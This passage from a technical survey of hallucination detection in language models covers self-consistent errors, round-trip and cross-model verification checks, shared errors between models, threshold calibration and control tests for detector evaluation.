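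The closest evidence on how masking handles self-consistent errors is the drop that Tan and colleagues found for token probabilities, since MCNLL also relies on the probability of the answer. But they tested only autoregressive models. Diffusion models tend to restore their own tokens, which suggests the same weakness but is not direct evidence about self-consistent errors.

The inference is weakest for checks that rebuild the question, because a model that always names Sydney as Australia's capital may not connect Sydney back to "capital of Australia". If it has learned the error in both directions, it will rebuild the original question and the wrong answer will pass. A direct test would collect self-consistent errors and measure r_W on them for each form of the check.

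### Whether detectors find errors or inconsistency

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) argue that existing detectors measure consistency rather than correctness. They gave 16 models the same multiple-choice questions in several formats, for example by shuffling the options. They counted an answer as consistent if two randomly chosen formats led to the same choice at least 80% of the time.

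On a question about which drug to give a pregnant woman with possible Lyme disease, Llama3-8B's answer changed with the order of the options. Its chat version always gave tetracycline, which carries known risks in pregnancy. A standard benchmark counts one wrong answer for each model, even though a user who asked again might notice that Llama3-8B's answer was a guess, while the chat version would repeat the same misinformation.

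The researchers then examined four detectors on three datasets. Two detectors used token probabilities, one used the similarity of embeddings, and one was an adapted version of SelfCheckGPT. For each model, the researchers averaged the detector scores in each group of answers and tested whether the groups differed. Scores differed significantly, at the 5% level, between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of detector and dataset, and between right and wrong answers in six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were consistent, none of the detectors separated right answers from wrong ones.

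These results show that the detectors track consistency more reliably than correctness, but six of the 12 results were significant, which is too many to conclude that the detectors don't track correctness at all. The test compares averages, so it doesn't measure how well a detector would sort individual answers. The models were fairly old, and all the questions were multiple-choice.

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, count only unstable output as hallucination. They classify a stable wrong answer as bias or missing knowledge. They argue that the two problems have different causes and need different remedies. Simplifying a model may reduce instability, but missing knowledge has to be supplied. They also point out that instability causes practical problems even when average accuracy is good, since rewording one instruction can derail an automated task with many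 steps.

In one study, researchers measured stability by rewording a question, having the model answer each version with greedy decoding, and calculating the share of answers that matched the most common one. When they asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters for the largest planet, this share was 20%, and the answers included Jupiter, Neptune and Saturn. After they removed about a third of the model's parameters and retrained it, the share rose to 60%, but the most common answer was now the sun. By their definition, the second model hallucinates less on this question, so they warn against using stability as a goal on its own. Their evidence comes from a single small model, and their company is developing the compression method they used.

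The distinction both papers make between stable and unstable errors is useful, but it isn't a reason to leave stable errors out of the count. A patient given the wrong drug is no safer if the model recommends that drug every time. Alansari and Luqman's broader definition of hallucination includes both kinds of error, and Farquhar and colleagues' term "confabulation" already covers the unstable kind.

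The choice of definition also changes the reported scores. When Tan and colleagues left out self-consistent errors, semantic entropy looked like an excellent detector, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know which errors each test set contained.

### What a detector can learn without examples of errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) argues mathematically that a detector needs labeled errors. In its setup, K is the set of all true statements and G is the set of statements a model produces. The detector has a list of candidates for K and receives statements from K one at a time. It can also check whether any statement belongs to G or to a candidate. It succeeds if, after finitely many steps, it settles permanently on the correct verdict on whether G contains anything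 false.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a detector trained only on true examples can detect hallucinations only if it could also work out from those examples which of the candidate sets of statements is the true one. Earlier work in learning theory had shown that very few collections of candidate sets allow this.

Suppose a model produces an endless list of statements, and either all of them are true or only a finite number are. A detector that has received a million true examples from the list cannot determine which, because the true statements might end there or continue forever. More true examples never remove this doubt, but a single statement from the list labeled "false" would show that only a finite number are true.

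The second theorem generalizes this. If the detector receives every possible statement with a correct label, it can always succeed by checking whether the model produces any statement labeled false.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns whether a model ever produces a false statement, not whether a particular answer is wrong, and it leaves out prompts. The detector can take any finite amount of time, but its final verdict must be right in every case, so the theorem doesn't rule out a check that is right most of the time, such as one with an AUROC of 0.75. For round trips, it does support the more limited point that collecting more reproduced answers can't establish the assumption that r_C is greater than r_W. A tester needs examples of both right and wrong answers to test that assumption.

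### True answers that do not come back

Round-trip checks also flag some true answers because the model fails to reproduce them. No published study appears to measure how often these false alarms occur with creative writing or with lists that have many valid members, but they are easy to predict in both cases from how the checks work.

If a model writes a story about a lighthouse keeper called Ingrid and the tester removes the name, the restored version may call her Marta. Neither name is false. For invented details like this, the check measures how many names would suit the story, and no threshold can make it measure truth. A tester should therefore exclude invented details and check only claims about the real world, such as the date of a war the story mentions.

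Lists cause a similar problem. Suppose a user asks for three Danish architects, and the model picks three at random from the ten it can correctly name. If the tester asks again, each original name has a 30% chance of returning, although all three are correct. A false name that the model strongly associates with Denmark could return more often, so r_W could exceed r_C. It is safer to include the name in the question and ask for the property that puts it on the list, as in "What was Arne Jacobsen's nationality and profession?"

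Wording can also produce false alarms when the score depends on token probabilities. Suppose a ten-token sentence contains a one-token name to which the model gives a probability of 0.99, and each of the other nine tokens has a probability of 0.8 because other phrasings would also work. The geometric mean is 0.82, so a check that flags scores below 0.95 would flag the sentence even though the model was almost certain of the name.

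Huang and colleagues observed this effect in a version of Mistral-7B after the first stage of post-training. The base model answered in about three tokens, and 13% of its answers were both right and above the 0.95 threshold. The new version wrote sentences of around 11 tokens, and the share fell to 0.4%, even though the model had become more certain about the first token of its answers. MCNLL has the same weakness. Comparing only the fact, or grouping answers by meaning, avoids it.

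Rare facts are harder to deal with because a model may have learned an obscure date well enough to give it once but not every time. In Huang and colleagues' main comparison, between 30% and 55% of the chat models' right answers fell below the 0.95 threshold. Some probably fell below it because of their wording, but others must reflect real uncertainty.

Ganesh and colleagues question whether flagging a right answer is a false alarm if the answer depends on the format of the prompt. On TruthfulQA and the medical benchmark Med-HALT, they report accuracies of 25 to 30%, but the models were both right and consistent on only 15 to 20% of the questions. They recommend treating these format-dependent right answers with the same caution as inconsistent wrong ones. That makes sense when assessing a model, since the next user may get a different answer. But someone deciding whether to keep a particular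 answer still loses a true statement by discarding it.

The wording of the return prompt can create further false alarms. Huang and colleagues asked models to review their own answers and correct any error or uncertainty. On Llama-3-8B, this removed 4.9% of the confident errors but also lost 18.6% of the right answers. A model built from Llama 3.1 kept only 1.9% of its right answers. Although this was self-review rather than a round trip, it is a good reason to ask for a missing fact without hinting that the earlier answer was wrong.

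### Bringing in a second model

Catching an error that a model makes consistently usually requires information from outside that model, such as documents. When Ganesh and colleagues supplied retrieved passages, the models made fewer errors overall, and some of their consistent errors became inconsistent because different wordings of a question retrieved different passages. If no suitable documents are available, the tester can use a second model.

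The main argument for using a second model is that it may not share the first one's mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Llama may have sometimes given Qwen's wrong answer on the other questions, so a single answer from Llama could match Qwen's error more than 9.6% of the time.

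Using a second model for the return trip also changes r_C, because the verifier can restore a right answer only if it has learned the relevant facts. Suppose the verifier reproduces 10% of the first model's wrong answers. If it reproduces 80% of the right ones, a yes-or-no check has an AUROC of 0.85. If it reproduces only 50%, the AUROC is 0.70, and the check wrongly flags half of the right answers. A verifier that has learned few of the relevant facts can therefore disagree with the first model often without helping much to detect hallucinations.

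Tan and colleagues' own method, the cross-model probe, doesn't ask the verifier to answer the question. The verifier processes the question and the first model's answer in a single run, and a probe scores its hidden state. A second probe scores the hidden state of the model that wrote the answer. The final score is

score = (1 − λ) × s_M + λ × s_V

where s_M is the score from the original model, s_V is the score from the verifier, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the researchers chose using separate labeled examples.

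On self-consistent errors, adding the verifier raised the mean AUROC from 0.81 to 0.86 when the researchers trained and tested the probes on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 when the datasets differed. The choice of verifier mattered. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on SciQ, where the original model's probe scored 0.825 on its own:

| Verifier | Verifier alone | Both models | Weight on the verifier |
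|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

The larger verifiers did almost as well alone as in combination, so a tester could use an open model to check answers from a commercial model whose hidden states are inaccessible. The method still needs training on answers labeled right or wrong.

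*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) uses only the text of the answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues trained a neural network to get as much information as possible from the agreement between a model's own samples. The best existing sampling methods performed almost as well, which suggests that a better formula for measuring agreement would add little. Including answers from a second model improved the best achievable performance, even when the second model was weaker.

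Running a large verifier on every question is expensive. If the first model has 7 billion parameters and the verifier has 70 billion, the verifier adds about ten times the original computation. The researchers therefore check in two stages:

1. The first model answers the question ten times, and a program measures how much the answers disagree.
2. If they disagree very little, the program accepts the answer. If they disagree a lot, it flags the answer.
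3. In between, the verifier also answers ten times, and the program decides according to how well the two models' answers match.

One study tested 20 pairs of models on three question-answering datasets. With Llama-3-70B as the verifier, the largest gain in AUROC over using the first model's samples alone averaged 0.07 to 0.10. Keeping 95% of that gain required running the verifier on 72 to 86.5% of the questions, while keeping 70% required running it on 40 to 49%.

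This design can miss self-consistent errors. Ten identical wrong answers show almost no disagreement, so the program accepts them without running the verifier. When a question has many valid answers, the samples may be scattered enough that the program flags a true answer, also without running the verifier. A tester can avoid the first problem by setting the lower threshold to zero, so that the verifier also checks answers on which all the samples agree. This takes more computation, but a second model is most useful for those answers.

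### When two models share an error

A second model can't expose an error that it also makes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs drawn from 15 open models with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. Both models in a pair judged the same statements, and the researchers measured how often both accepted a false one. If the models accept false statements at rates p_1 and p_2, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate at which both accept the same false statement is

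FA = p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1 (1 − p_1) p_2 (1 − p_2))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false statements and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.36. Then 9.8% of false statements get past both models. Picking a verifier from a different family, so that ρ falls to 0.26, would lower that rate from 9.8% to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but picking a verifier that accepts only 10% of false statements would lower it from 9.8% to 6.3%. In this example, a more accurate verifier helps more than a less similar one.

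With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate of shared errors was only slightly lower for different families (8.9%, compared with 9.8%). With another type of probe, the rate of shared errors was higher for different families (8.9%, compared with 8.4%).

These rates measure something different from Tan and colleagues' 9.6%, although the numbers are similar. Tan and colleagues counted the share of one model's stable errors that the other model also made consistently. Gorbett and colleagues counted shared errors as a proportion of all false statements. In the example where each model accepts 20% of false statements and both accept the same 9.8%, the second model shares about half of the first one's errors.

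How often models make the same error also depends on the type of question. Two models that wrongly accept a statement have necessarily made the same error, whereas an open question allows many different wrong answers. Multiple-choice questions are in between. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%.

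*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models are more likely to share errors if they come from the same developer, use the same base architecture, or are individually more accurate. A stronger verifier makes fewer mistakes, but they may be more like those of another strong model. Tan and colleagues got their best results with a verifier that was larger than the original model and from a different family. Even such a verifier can agree with a wrong answer, and Ding found that confident errors recur across providers more often than chance would predict.

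A tester can find some shared errors without labels by asking models about opposite statements. Gorbett and colleagues use the statements that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten. In six of those pairs, both also accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they accept the false statement and reject the true one, which looks the same as a correct pair of answers.

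The researchers also trained a classifier to pick out the false statements among those that both models accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets.

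## Setting a threshold and testing the detector

The reproduction rates r_C and r_W change with the model, the task and the decoding settings, so a threshold from a published study may not suit another use. A tester can set one in five steps:

1. Collect answers that the model wrote under normal conditions on the intended task, and label each as right or wrong.
2. Choose a form of the check that suits them, such as single-fact questions for biographies or regenerated endings for calculations.
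3. Divide the labeled answers into three parts, and use the first to compare perturbation strengths, such as different keep rates.
4. Set the threshold on the second part.
5. Run the finished check once on the third part, and report that result.

The data used for tuning and the data used for the final test have to be separate because the setting that scores best out of many usually does so partly by luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true AUROC of 0.70, and their measured values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured value will be about 0.76 on average. All answers to the same question should go into the same part of the data, or the tester may tune the check to questions that appear again in the final test.

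Poor labels can also make the wrong detector look better. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two ways of labeling answers: GPT-4o-mini's judgment and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer. When Mistral-7B answered questions from NQ Open, average token improbability had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE-L labels but only 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini's. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual ROUGE-L cutoff, whether or not they were accurate. Such labels raise the score of any detector that responds to length. In a human review of 200 answers, many chosen because the two methods disagreed, GPT-4o-mini matched the human labels much more closely than ROUGE-L did.

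### Choosing the threshold

A tester can limit either the share of right answers that the check flags or the share of wrong answers among those it accepts. The first limit requires only the scores of right answers. To flag no more than 10% of them, the tester sets the threshold so that 10% of the right answers in the second part have scores more suspect than the threshold.

The second limit is closer to what a user cares about. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, choose the loosest threshold that keeps the error rate among accepted answers within the target. On biomedical questions answered by Ministral 8B, thresholds based on entropy let through far more errors than the strict targets allowed. Many wrong answers had such low entropy that tightening the threshold didn't remove them. Adding a classifier trained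 on labeled answers brought the error rate closer to the target.

The rule can also fail by chance. With a target of 5%, each wrong answer accepted must be offset by 19 right ones. As the tester loosens the threshold, the error rate can rise above the target and then fall below it again after a lucky run of right answers. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which always taking the loosest passing threshold exceeds the target error rate on new data. Their method first uses separate data to find a strict threshold with a safety margin, then loosens it by a limited number of steps. If no threshold passes, the system answers nothing. The guarantee holds on average over repeated calibrations, so an individual threshold can still miss the target.

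*I-CALM* (2026) describes another safeguard, which compares the target with an upper confidence limit instead of the observed error rate. The tester starts at a threshold fixed in advance, counts the accepted answers and the errors among them, and loosens the threshold only while the upper limit stays within the target. If 9 of 300 accepted answers are wrong, the observed rate is 3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 5.2%, so the threshold fails a 5% target. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted answers to pass that target. A tester who tries several starting points needs a stricter confidence level for each, because every extra attempt raises the chance that a threshold passes by luck.

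### When errors are rare

Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 60 are unstable errors, 40 are self-consistent errors and 900 are true. A check flags 80% of the unstable errors, 10% of the self-consistent ones and 15% of the true answers:

| | Answers | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable errors | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Self-consistent errors | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| True answers | 900 | 135 | 765 |
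| Total | 1,000 | 187 | 813 |
| Share wrong | 10% | 28% | 5.9% |

The check finds 52 of the 100 errors, but 135 of its 187 flags are false alarms. The error rate falls from 10% across all answers to 5.9% among those it doesn't flag. Catching every unstable error would lower it only to 4.5%, because the 36 self-consistent errors would remain.

As a yes-or-no check, this detector has an AUROC of 0.685. If only 1% of the answers were wrong, with the same mix of errors, the AUROC would still be 0.685, but only 3.4% of the flags would be correct. AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one, so it doesn't depend on how common wrong answers are. To judge how reliable the flags are, a tester needs to measure the share that are correct at the chosen threshold and at the error rate expected in use.

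Now suppose the developer switches to a better model that makes half as many unstable errors, and the check still flags each kind of answer at the same rate. The new model produces 30 unstable errors, 40 self-consistent errors and 930 true answers. The check flags about 168 answers, of which 28 are wrong, so the share of flagged answers that are wrong falls from 28% to about 17%. The error rate among unflagged answers falls slightly, to 5.0%, but 36 of the 42 errors the check misses are self-consistent.

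Rare errors also make the test less certain. If a detector catches 4 of 40 self-consistent errors, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate is roughly 3% to 24%. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) shows the same problem with rare right answers. Two small models answered 200 trivia questions each and got only 5 to 12 right, so the confidence intervals for AUROC were 0.13 to 0.36 wide. On one model, a simple word-overlap score reached 0.836, compared with 0.723 for SelfCheckGPT, but the test was too small to show which was better.

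### Scores that measure difficulty

A detector can get a high AUROC by recognizing hard questions without recognizing wrong answers. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two questions and ten answers to each. Nine answers to the first question are right, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. One answer to the second is right, and all ten get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 within either question, where the right and wrong answers have the same score.

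They then tested four measures of token certainty on five models, using mathematics and science questions. Averaged over the benchmarks, every measure on every model separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. On GPT-OSS-20B, the measures were close to chance at separating right from wrong answers to the same question.

A method that gives one score per question, such as semantic entropy, always has a within-question AUROC of 0.5. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports within-question results only for detectors that score each answer. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC of one of these detectors, HARP, fell much more than the others' when answers were compared within each question instead of pooled across questions.

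Recognizing hard questions can still help someone decide which answers to review, but it can't help them choose between two answers to the same question, and it will tend to miss errors on easy questions. A tester should therefore collect several answers to some of the questions and report both the pooled and within-question figures. The within-question figure can't replace the pooled one because it excludes questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.

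### Combining several scores

Different scores catch different errors, but flagging an answer whenever any one score flags it increases false alarms. If three independent scores each flag 10% of correct answers, this rule flags about 27%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) adapts a statistical method that limits this increase.

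The tester first collects n cases that the model got right and calculates every score for them. For a new case, the program converts each score into a p-value, which measures how unusual that score would be for a right answer:

p = (1 + number of the n cases that look at least as suspect) / (1 + n)

It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with

c_j = (j / K) × α / [(1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

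where α is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and ε is a safety margin for the limited number of known cases. The program flags the new case if any p-value is at or below its cutoff.

Suppose there are three scores and 999 known right answers, α is 10%, and ε is 0 for simplicity. The cutoffs are 0.018, 0.036 and 0.055. For a new answer, 24 of the right answers look at least as suspect on the first score, 29 on the second and 399 on the third, which gives p-values of 0.025, 0.030 and 0.400. The smallest p-value is above its cutoff of 0.018, but the second smallest is below its cutoff of 0.036, so the program flags the answer. The first two scores are both moderately unusual, and neither would have been enough by itself.

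Li and colleagues combined four measures of agreement between samples and tested the combination on four models. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it caught 57 to 71% of the cases labeled as hallucinations on CoQA and 82 to 91% on TriviaQA. It was the best method in only three of the eight settings, but it avoided the low detection rates that single scores had in some settings. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, word overlap caught 73% on CoQA but only 45% on TriviaQA, while the combination caught 68% on CoQA and 91% on TriviaQA.

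The guarantee on false alarms did not fully apply in these tests. The 1,000 known cases were too few for it, and the researchers adjusted the cutoffs by experiment to reach 10%. They also used ROUGE-L for the labels and counted a question as free of hallucination only if at least 18 of 20 samples passed, so the guarantee doesn't cover a true answer to a question the model usually gets wrong. Because all four scores measure agreement, combining them can do little to catch self-consistent errors. A round-trip check could supply one of the scores if it catches errors the others miss.

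### Detectors that exploit the benchmark

A detector can also score well on a test by recognizing how researchers built the dataset. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) evaluated 22 detection methods on six benchmarks. In four of these, the prompt already contained the answer text. On HaluEval, one of the four, a baseline reached an AUROC of 0.98 by comparing only the wording of the wrong and reference answers, without using anything from inside the model.

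The paper's detector, DRIFT, is a classifier trained on how hidden states change between the model's layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers. On HaluBench, where the answers were also freely written, DRIFT and an older probe both scored 0.91. The wording baseline scored 0.77 there, so wording may still explain part of the result. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.54.

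RAGTruth, which tests whether answers follow supplied documents, was the hardest benchmark. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their detailed results include a 0.78 for a classifier based on how much hidden states vary between samples, so the claim that no method works on RAGTruth is doubtful. Their warning about answers placed in the prompt is better supported and also applies to round-trip checks. If researchers wrote the wrong answers, a model may fail to restore them simply because it would never have written them, which makes r_W look lower than it is.

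In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that are supposed to judge a model's reasoning. They altered the reasoning traces but kept the original right-or-wrong labels. The FORCE test replaced every final answer with the correct one, and the REMOVE test deleted the steps that stated the answer. The rest of the reasoning stayed the same, so a detector that judged the reasoning should have kept working in both tests.

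Several detectors did not pass the FORCE and REMOVE tests. RACE, which combines the consistency of reasoning with that of answers, had an AUROC of 0.76 in the FORCE test and 0.55 in the REMOVE test on an object-tracking task with Gemma-3-27B. On difficult science questions with the same model, it scored 0.24 in FORCE and 0.59 in REMOVE. A detector based only on word use and the structure of the steps was much more stable, partly because it is designed to ignore answer announcements. Zollicoffer and colleagues call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a detector can pass them without verifying any logic.

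Prefix consistency compares only final answers, so a reproduced answer shouldn't count as evidence that the steps leading to it are sound. This limitation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right.

### Control tests

Three controls can expose most of these problems before anyone relies on the check.

The first is to shuffle the right-or-wrong labels at random and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of settings and any training. The average AUROC on the third part should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value suggests that information about the test answers has leaked into the earlier steps. Hussain and Kantarcioglu shuffled only the test labels, 30 times, and left the trained detector unchanged. That shows how much AUROC can vary by chance, but it can't reveal a leak, because any fixed score will average about 0.5 under such shuffling.

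Length alone makes a good baseline because wrong answers are often longer. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, nearly as high as semantic entropy's 0.732. The gap was larger on Llama 3.1 (0.721 against 0.773). If a round-trip check barely beats length, the tester should compare right and wrong answers of similar length to see whether the check adds anything. This is especially important for MCNLL, because most of its signal on one arithmetic benchmark came from answer length.

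Self-consistent errors also need a separate score. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026) sampled three answers per question and separated wrong answers that mostly agreed from those that did not. Disagreement between samples gave an AUROC 0.35 to 0.46 higher on the inconsistent errors than on the consistent ones. This comparison is partly circular, as in Tan and colleagues' test of semantic entropy, because agreement also defined the groups. Measures of variation in the whole response gave a smaller gap, 0.08 to 0.29, but it appeared in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

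To avoid the circularity, a tester can use one set of samples to classify the errors and run the check separately. Three samples are too few to classify them reliably, since about a fifth of the wrong answers changed groups when Darshan and colleagues used 18 instead. The tester should then report the share of each type of error that the check flags at the chosen threshold. With false alarms capped at 30%, Darshan and colleagues' most complete detector caught 92% of the scattered errors on TriviaQA and 58% of the repeated ones.

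### What to do with a flagged answer

In the example with 1,000 answers, 72% of the flags are false alarms, so a flag is a reason to check the answer further, not proof that it is wrong. The simplest response is to abstain. Withholding all 187 flagged answers raises the accuracy of the answers shown from 90% to 94.1%, but the user loses 135 true answers. That may be acceptable when a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

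*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) studies a milder option, replacing a doubtful claim with a less specific one. The system might write that a building opened "in the 1970s" instead of in 1974. This preserves useful information if only the detail is wrong. A vaguer date wouldn't correct the invented claim about Utzon's Ravnholt Medal, since he never received that medal.

Retrieving evidence can also correct the error. The system searches for documents about the flagged claim and revises the claim if they contradict it. Searching only for flagged answers takes 187 searches instead of 1,000, but it skips the 36 self-consistent errors that the check missed. Searching for every claim is safer for medical doses or legal citations. If the search finds nothing relevant, the claim may still be true, so the system should abstain or pass it to a person.

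Human review makes sense when the evidence conflicts or a mistake would be expensive. Suppose a review costs $2, an error that reaches the user costs $10, and reviewers recognize every error they are shown. Reviewing the 187 flagged answers costs $374 and prevents $520 in losses. After the switch to the better model, reviewing 168 answers costs about $335 and prevents only $280 in losses, so reviewing at the old threshold loses money. At these prices, an answer is worth reviewing only if its chance of being wrong is above 20%. The tester should tighten the threshold until even the least suspect flagged answers are above 20%.

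Reviewers should also receive a small random sample of unflagged answers. In the original example, 100 of these would contain about six errors, most of them self-consistent. Without that sample, the tester could not detect a rise in errors that the check misses. The new labels can also help reset the threshold when the model, prompt or type of question changes.
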